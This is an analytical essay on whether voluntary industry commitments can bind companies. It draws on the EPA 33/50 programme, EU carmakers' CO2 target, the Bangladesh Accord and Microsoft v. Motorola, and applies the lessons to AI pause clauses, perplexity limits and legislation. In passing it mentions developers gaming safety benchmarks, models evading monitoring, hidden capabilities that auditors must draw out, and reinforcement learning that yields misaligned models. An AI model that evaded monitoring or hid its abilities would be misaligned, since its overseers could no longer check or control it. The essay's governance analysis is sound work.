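In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) gives the goals as reductions of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and the EPA measured both against 1988 releases. The goals were precise but national, and each company that joined could choose its own reduction and how to achieve it. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (Resources) describes the praise and awards the EPA offered participants. The EPA had no penalty for companies that fell short, but anyone could follow participants' progress in the Toxics Release Inventory.

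About 17% of eligible companies joined, including many of the largest polluters, and the participants accounted for 61% of the 1988 releases. By 1995 total releases nationwide had fallen by 55%, more than the goal required.

It is much less clear how much of this reduction the programme caused. About 28% of it, or roughly 15 of the 55 percentage points, came before the programme could have had much effect, which leaves about 40 points to explain. Two of the 17 chemicals were also being phased out by law because they damage the ozone layer. Companies that never joined reduced their releases too.

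Economists have disagreed about the rest. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participants cut their releases by more than non-participants did, but by less than the programme's goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) (a different Khanna) looked at individual plants and found little evidence that participation made a difference. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used plant data, because studies of whole companies had produced mixed results. More recent estimates, which follow participants until 2013, are favourable again and suggest that participants made their largest cuts after the programme ended.

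The disagreement has lasted because companies chose whether to join. A company that already planned to cut its emissions had good reason to sign up and collect an award. Innes and Sam (2008) examined another possible motive, the hope of lighter enforcement by regulators. There is also a bias in the other direction. If companies cut their releases because they feared new rules, non-participants would have had the same fear, and comparing the two groups would hide the effect. Evaluations of the White House AI commitments face the same difficulties, with 16 companies instead of thousands and no equivalent of the emissions database.

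Despite the uncertainty, the EPA was running more than 50 voluntary programmes by 2014, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014).

### European carmakers' 140-gram target

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) recorded the target, named the test for measuring it, and set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The Commission and ACEA would monitor progress together. If the industry missed the target for reasons within its control, the Commission intended to propose a law.

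The carmakers made this promise under threat of legislation, so it was not very voluntary. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. In 1997 the industry offered 155 grams under an outgoing test, equivalent to 169 grams under the new one. The Commission dismissed this as "business as usual". At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, it presented ideas for a law with financial penalties and even sales bans, and made clear that it would not accept anything weaker than 140 grams. ACEA offered 140 grams the next month. The companies particularly feared the European Parliament, which had talked of 90 grams and could vote on a law but not on a voluntary agreement.

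The target applied only to the industry as a whole, so no individual company had a number it could miss. In 1998 PSA's cars averaged 173 grams and Daimler-Benz's 227, but the companies never agreed how to divide the reduction between them. ACEA gave the Commission only combined figures, and internal documents described releasing company figures as "dangerous".

The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) shows that ACEA's members beat the interim target, averaging 163.7 grams in 2003. But in 2008 they averaged 153.3 grams, a cut of about 33 grams when they had promised about 46. Japanese and Korean carmakers, who had made the same promise for 2009, reached about 143 and 142 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on emission rules.

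The legislation that the Commission had threatened came a decade later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams, to be phased in from 2012 to 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and required the Commission to publish each manufacturer's results. Until 2018, the penalty per car for exceeding the target was €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and was 5 grams over would have owed €235 million (€5 + €15 + €25 + 2 × €95 = €235 per car). From 2019, when every excess gram cost €95, it would have owed €475 million.

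The industry reached 130 grams in 2013, two years before the rule applied in full, but some of that progress appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. Carmakers had become better at passing the test, and AI developers could do the same with a safety benchmark, probably more quickly.

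### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, Western clothing brands and two global union federations signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). No law required the brands to sign, but those that did entered a contract with the unions. About 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that later represented the unions.

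The text required an inspector to report on each factory within two weeks of a visit and publish the report within six. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines, and stop buying from any supplier that still refused after a warning. One important clause was much looser, requiring brands to negotiate prices that made it "financially feasible" for factories to pay for the repairs.

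The chief inspector could not work for the brands, the unions or the factories. A committee hired the inspector but had no right to interfere with inspections or with what the inspector published. The brands and the unions had equal numbers on the committee, and its neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization. METR has much less freedom at Anthropic, which can redact METR's reports.

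Either side could take a dispute to the committee and then to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, welcomed the agreement but complained that nobody with experience of international arbitration seemed to have checked its arbitration clause.

The unions took two brands, whose names remain secret, to arbitration in 2016. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to agree on prices that would cover the cost of the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the two sides first had to agree on the rules and the location. In September 2017, more than a year after the first claim, the arbitrators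 ruled that they could hear the cases. Both brands settled within the next five months, before a hearing planned for March 2018.

The brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) adds that the unions expected the settlements to pay for work at over 200 factories. Because the cases settled, no arbitrator had to interpret "financially feasible", the vaguest phrase in the contract. The brands presumably settled because they did not want to risk a ruling on it.

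By the programme's own count, factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections when the original agreement ended in 2018, though many repairs were late. North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, had set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which reported a repair rate of about 93% by the end of 2018 even though it gave unions no comparable right to take the retailers to arbitration. This makes it doubtful that the arbitration clause explains the first programme's repairs. Both schemes had inspectors, deadlines and the power to cut off a factory's orders, and these may have mattered more than the brands' own legal exposure.

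Two studies give some independent evidence. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other industries. Working conditions improved after the collapse, while women's wages rose at first but later fell. The study measured the combined effect of all the reforms of the period, including a higher minimum wage, so it does not isolate the effect of the Accord. Boudreau (2021), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, ran a randomised experiment with 29 retailers and clothing companies in 84 factories. When the companies enforced a legal requirement to have safety committees, the factories complied with it more fully and their safety measures improved. This is the best causal evidence in any of the five cases, but it concerns buyers enforcing a rule on suppliers, and no customer has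 similar leverage over a frontier AI developer, except perhaps a government or a large cloud provider.

### Microsoft v. Motorola and the price of "reasonable"

Phones and games consoles can work together because their makers follow shared technical standards, such as Wi-Fi. A standard may depend on hundreds of patents. Once manufacturers have built products around the standard, a patent owner could demand almost any price, so standards bodies ask owners to promise to license their patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Motorola made this promise for its patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a standard for compressing video.

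In October 2010 Motorola sent Microsoft two letters, one about its Wi-Fi patents and the other about its H.264 patents. In each, it asked for 2.25% of the price of every product that used the patents, which would have been $4.50 on a $200 Xbox. Microsoft sued in Seattle for breach of contract.

In 2013 Judge James Robart worked out what "reasonable" meant by imagining a negotiation between two sensible parties who knew about the promise. For H.264 he relied mainly on a patent pool, in which many owners license their patents together for a single fee. If Motorola had joined the pool, it would have earned about 0.185 cents for each Microsoft product. Pool members also benefit from using one another's patents, and Robart valued this benefit at twice the royalty. He added the two amounts to get a rate of 0.555 cents per product.

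For Wi-Fi he averaged three figures: 6.114 cents, derived from a patent pool; about 3.5 cents, derived from a chipmaker's licensing rates; and 0.8 cents, derived from a consultant's valuation that Motorola had once commissioned. The average was 3.471 cents per Xbox.

| Patents | Motorola's request on a $200 Xbox | Robart's reasonable range | Robart's rate | Request as a multiple of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
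| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 to 16.389 cents | 0.555 cents | About 810 |
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 0.8 to 19.5 cents | 3.471 cents | About 130 |

The ranges are so wide, with the top of the H.264 range almost 30 times the bottom, that Robart's calculation did not show that "reasonable" has one exact meaning. But Motorola's request was more than 20 times the top of either range. A court can often tell that someone has gone far beyond what a vague term allows, even if it can't say exactly where the limit is.

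Robart had already ruled that an opening offer could be too high without breaking the promise, as long as it was made in good faith. A jury therefore had to consider Motorola's conduct as a whole, including its attempts to have Microsoft's products banned from sale. The jury found a breach and awarded about $14.5 million. Most of this covered the cost of moving a Microsoft warehouse out of Germany, where Motorola had sought a ban. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

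The pledge was enforceable because it was part of an exchange. The standards bodies would not normally include a patented technology in a standard without such a promise, and in return, every manufacturer came to need Motorola's patents. Microsoft was not a party to that exchange, but it could sue as a third-party beneficiary because the promise was meant to protect companies that used the standards. Most AI safety pledges are not part of an exchange and have no obvious group of beneficiaries.

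Robart could also compare Motorola's request with the rates other companies had agreed to for similar patents. A judge deciding whether a developer's controls were "robust" would have no benchmark as easy to use as a market rate.

### What the five cases have in common

| Commitment | Precision | Who checked | Penalty | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Low | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used in the period studied | General | Members cut emissions no faster than non-members |
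| 33/50 | High for the country, none for each company | Anyone, through a compulsory public database | None | Considerable, since new air pollution rules covered many of the chemicals | Goal beaten, but the cause is in dispute |
| Carmakers' target | High for the industry, none for each company | The Commission and the industry | None, apart from a new law | Strong and explicit | Missed by 13 grams |
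| Bangladesh Accord | Mostly high | An independent inspector | Binding arbitration | Weak for the brands, though public pressure was intense | Most hazards fixed; two cases settled |
| Patent pledge | Low | The companies that wanted licences | Damages in court | Some, from competition authorities | A court set the rate and a jury awarded $14.5 million |

The more precise commitments were not consistently the more successful ones. The carmakers missed the clearest numerical target, while Motorola had to pay for breaking a much vaguer promise. Microsoft, under the patent pledge, and the global unions, under the Bangladesh Accord, had both a legal right to complain and enough money to use it. Such outside parties are unusual, and members of the public who worry about a dangerous AI model have no comparable organisation with a contract it can enforce.

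The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which summarises King's later work, reaches a similar view from a wider set of programmes. The more effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for updating the rules as circumstances change.

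Five cases cannot prove any of this. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and researchers rarely study pledges that companies kept or forgot without much notice. The cases also differ in too many ways. The Bangladesh Accord had exact terms, an independent inspector, arbitration and a recent disaster behind it, and nobody can tell from one example which of these made it effective.

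Broader reviews are more reliable, though they mostly cover environmental programmes. The OECD concluded in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) that companies had met the targets of most of the schemes it examined, but that very few schemes had achieved much more than would have happened anyway. This suggests that companies often promise what they already expect to do. In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined studies covering more than 30,000 firms. On average, participants in voluntary programmes did not improve more than non-participants, and the results were worst where participants monitored themselves, which is how most AI safety frameworks began.

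### How AI differs

The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. In a group of six companies, each can watch the others, and each suffers directly if one of them causes a scandal. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful. It had few members, and it could also turn to a regulator. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

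But nuclear companies also had the advantage of hardly competing with one another. AI developers compete intensely, and Anthropic gave fear of losing to a rival as its main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. A small group of companies competing this hard may easily detect one another's broken promises but still be unwilling to keep their own.

The speed of change in AI also makes earlier voluntary commitments hard to copy. European carmakers had ten years to meet one target on one test, and even then a new test caused confusion during the negotiations. An AI developer may release several generations of models in two years, and a test that is difficult for one may be trivial for the next. A regulator that waited a decade to replace a failed AI pledge with a law, as the European Union did with cars, would be responding to obsolete technology.

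The biggest difference between chemical companies and AI developers is probably what outsiders can measure. Factories emit chemicals every day, so King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants over ten years. They left out accidents because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. The worst harms that AI developers promise to prevent have not happened, so developers with good and poor safeguards may have identical records until something goes badly wrong.

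The Bangladesh inspectors had a similar problem, since very few unsafe buildings collapse in any given year. They counted hazards instead, such as locked exits and overloaded columns, and published which ones the factories had fixed. Outside inspectors could do something like this for AI by checking whether a developer isolates its tests, monitors its agents and protects its model weights. But while the building inspectors could calculate how much weight a column would bear, nobody can yet calculate how much a particular safeguard reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a developer could pass every inspection and still be unsafe.

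## Would more exact wording make commitments bind?

More exact wording would make it easier to tell when a company has broken a promise, but someone would still need the authority to rule on the breach and a way to impose consequences for it. The drawback of exact wording is that the drafter has to settle the terms before anyone knows what the technology will look like.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers treat the question of how exact wording should be as a choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. A standard, such as "Do not drive at an excessive speed", leaves a court to decide that afterward. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

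A rule takes more work to write than a standard, since someone has to study the problem and choose a number. But a standard is harder to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict how a court will apply it, and the court has to work out what it requires when a case arises. Rules therefore take less work overall than standards when the same situation comes up often, but more when it comes up rarely or in many different forms.

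Suppose an exact test for dangerous hacking ability costs $2 million to design and $50,000 to run on each model, while a panel of experts applying a general standard costs $300,000 per model. The test saves $250,000 per model, so it recovers its design cost after eight models. If models change so much that the test is useless after four, the panel would have been cheaper, at $1.2 million against $2.2 million. The case for a general standard is therefore stronger when a risk is unfamiliar, because the test costs more to design, or when it is changing, because the test goes out of date sooner.

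However, the comparison assumes that a court or agency will apply the standard. Under most safety frameworks, the developer applies its own standard, so a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" leaves it much the same discretion as an explicit reservation would. It would also be reckless to wait until after a catastrophe to judge whether a developer had been careful enough. An outside body could avoid both problems by applying the standard after training but before release.

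The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, from early 2024, criticised Anthropic's first policy for not defining the phrase "substantially increase". The Federation wanted developers to quantify their thresholds as far as possible, but worried that this could lead them to follow checklists that soon became obsolete instead of using their judgment. The tests used to check those thresholds may also be too weak. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argued that promises tied to a model's abilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to support such promises.

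### How exact numbers go out of date

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, was once a standard measure of language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If a developer had promised in 2020 to pause at 90%, it would have had to stop at GPT-4.1, whether or not that model was dangerous. With a threshold of 95%, it would never have had to stop, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model could not legitimately score much above 93%.

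The threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ computing operations, began to look too high within months. Anthropic had supported it as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. In December its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress.

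In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a commenter replied that "most" allows the largest models to exceed the threshold. SB 53 therefore probably still covers Anthropic as a company, but some of its duties may not apply to several very capable models. McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, though the law's narrow definition of an incident would have been an obstacle even without it.

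### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

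Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

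Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They called never building superintelligence at the cost of human control "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Their proposal had an exact unit of measurement but contained nothing yet that a company could breach. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

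Altman also suggested, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that perplexity could help companies meet their commitments under the White House Accord. If the signatories agreed on a perplexity number, part of the accord would have a much more precise meaning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought the measure had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

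The biggest limitation is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reported Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index of general ability.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
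|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thought a developer could make its score worse at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

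*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming, in which a model can never produce the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so it would pass any limit, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might have to read the training code and try to draw out abilities the company had hidden to catch subtler ones. Even a numerical limit can have open texture, because it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might change how it divides text into tokens for good engineering reasons and get a worse score as a side effect.

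Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because their models split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve much of this by testing every company's models on the same dataset.

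Any fixed number would also need frequent review. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would take about four and a half years to reach at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

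Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements and had acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure precisely. Estimating the speed-up, for example, requires guessing how much progress would happen without AI, as Anthropic's own research threshold does.

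Larsen and colleagues still supported a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicated it, because companies could improve a flawed standard over time. They worried more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it.

### Drafting devices

A drafter has other tools besides numbers. Some make a promise clearer, while others settle who decides or what a breach costs.

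| Device | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An operational test, with a named version and pass mark | The company decides what "dangerous" means | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| A default for unclear evidence | The company resolves every doubt in its own favour | Somebody must decide when evidence is unclear |
| A named outside interpreter | The company interprets its own words | The interpreter may depend on the company for money or access |
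| Notice before changes | The company amends a promise just before it applies | The company can still amend it early |
| A dated report | Outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted | The report may be incomplete |
| Arbitration | Nobody has authority to settle a dispute | Somebody needs a right to bring the claim |
| A financial penalty | A breach costs nothing | The company may treat the penalty as a fee |

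A default rule on whether OpenAI should assume long-range autonomy when its tests were inconclusive would have settled much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A 30-day notice rule would have stopped Anthropic from applying its narrower security standard eight days after amending it.

The outside interpreter is probably the hardest of these devices to get a company to accept. METR's staff can see a lot at Anthropic, but they only comment on its decisions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, but does not list interpreting its policy among their tasks.

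Arbitration and penalties need a contract, or something close to one. Under the Bangladesh Accord, unions could bring a claim, and an AI developer could give a nonprofit the same right in return for its work as a monitor. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss, and a nonprofit's loss would be hard to estimate. The developer could reduce this risk by placing money with an independent agent in advance, much as the smoke ball company deposited £1,000 with its bank. The sum has to be large enough to affect the developer's decision. If a three-month pause would cost a company $2 billion, it could choose to pay a $50 million penalty and continue.

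### A pause clause, rewritten

The following clause is invented, but its phrases resemble those in real policies:

> We will aim to pause a model if we judge that it has become dangerous at hacking, unless our competitors are less careful.

It contains all five kinds of vagueness. "Aim to" is a hedged verb. "Pause a model" is ambiguous, since it could mean stopping the model's training or holding back its release. "If we judge" reserves discretion, "dangerous at hacking" has open texture, and the last phrase is an escape clause. A drafter could deal with them in four stages.

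| Stage | New wording | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We will stop training a model, and will not release it, if we judge that it has become dangerous at hacking" | The hedged verb and the ambiguity | Reserved discretion, open texture and the escape clause |
| 2 | "...if it takes full control of three of the ten networks in Test Suite A, version 2, with its safeguards off" | Most of the open texture, and discretion over what is dangerous | Discretion over when and how well to run the test, and the escape clause |
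| 3 | "Laboratory B will run the test every two months and before release. If it has no clear result within 30 days, the model counts as having reached the mark" | Nearly all of the company's remaining discretion | The escape clause and a little open texture |
| 4 | "We may resume only if Laboratory B confirms that our safeguards keep the model below the mark, or that a competitor has released a model that reaches it" | The vagueness of the escape clause | The escape itself, which outsiders can now check, and a little open texture |

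The drafter could delete the competitor exception, but the company might then refuse to sign. The third stage also prevents the company from choosing when its duty begins, as OpenAI arguably could because it decided when to formally rate Astra Critical.

The remaining open texture is hard to remove. Someone may still have to decide whether a modified copy is the same model, or whether preparing data for the next run counts as training. The test will also miss some dangers. A model might do badly on the ten networks but be very good at tricking hospital staff into revealing their passwords. The drafter could add, "We will also stop if Laboratory B finds a comparable danger that the test does not measure." This restores a general standard, but the laboratory, rather than the company, applies it.

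Breaking the clause still has no consequence. The drafter could require the company to give 90 days' notice of any change, keep the old text in force for models already in training, and publish a report within 14 days of each test. These reports would resemble the public progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommended after scoring the White House commitments. A nonprofit that has a contract with the company could then take a breach to arbitration and claim a fixed sum. These additions would probably affect the company's behaviour more than further definitions would, though they would not make the wording clearer.

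### Would companies promise less?

A company's lawyers would probably object to almost every line of the rewritten clause. If companies lose money only for breaking exact promises, they have a reason to promise vaguely, or to promise only what they already planned to do. The public could then lose some restraint on companies and some useful information.

There is some evidence for this. In 2013 Gap publicly objected to the Bangladesh Accord's provisions on legal disputes and helped set up the rival scheme instead. Nike held back a report after the *Kasky* ruling, and Meta cited legal uncertainty among its reasons for not signing the European Code of Practice.

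Other companies have accepted the risk. Many brands joined the Bangladesh Accord despite its arbitration clause. Altman and Brockman offered their new commitment on superintelligence two weeks after California sued OpenAI over its public assurances. Their commitment partly supports both sides, because OpenAI still promised something important but left out the details that would make the promise enforceable.

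The main reply to the objection is that unenforced promises can do harm too. They can mislead people, as many readers of Anthropic's first policy discovered when the company dropped its commitment to pause. They can also delay legislation. The Federation of American Scientists supported safety frameworks but warned that they might make regulation seem less urgent. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for stricter regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, and an accord joined by most frontier developers looks quite similar.

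Voluntary promises sometimes lead to laws. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of early airlines, whose voluntary safety practices later became the basis for federal rules. Companies can show that a practice works before lawmakers require it, and SB 53 built on existing frameworks. But Wildeford thought AI might be moving too fast for this process, and that competition would keep pushing companies to abandon their promises without outside enforcement.

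The objection seems strongest for disclosure, since a company that fears a lawsuit over every sentence may publish less about its tests. It is weaker for promises to stop. If a company would withdraw such a promise as soon as breaking it had consequences, the promise was probably not restraining the company much. Drafters can also make companies less reluctant to disclose or make promises by capping the penalty and restricting who may claim it.

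### Amodei's proposal for a law

Legislation avoids part of this problem because a company cannot escape a legal duty by promising less. Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each frontier developer in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

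The waiting period is mostly a rule. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The power to block risky training is a standard, but a government would apply it before the harm occurred, which removes the main objection to letting developers apply their own standards.

A law would also weaken the case for the escape clause, because it would bind a company's American competitors too, though competition from foreign developers would still be a problem.

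The drafting problems would remain. "Much stronger" needs a measure, and developers could game any measure in the way Kaplan described. A developer could improve its models in small steps, each too small to trigger the wait. If it trained one model continuously, it could also dispute when training had ended and the 90 days had begun. SB 53's computing threshold did not last long, which suggests that legislators should put the duties in the statute and let an agency update the numbers.

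Until a law passes, companies can choose whether to follow the plan. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. No law required the delay or would have stopped Anthropic from ending it after a week.
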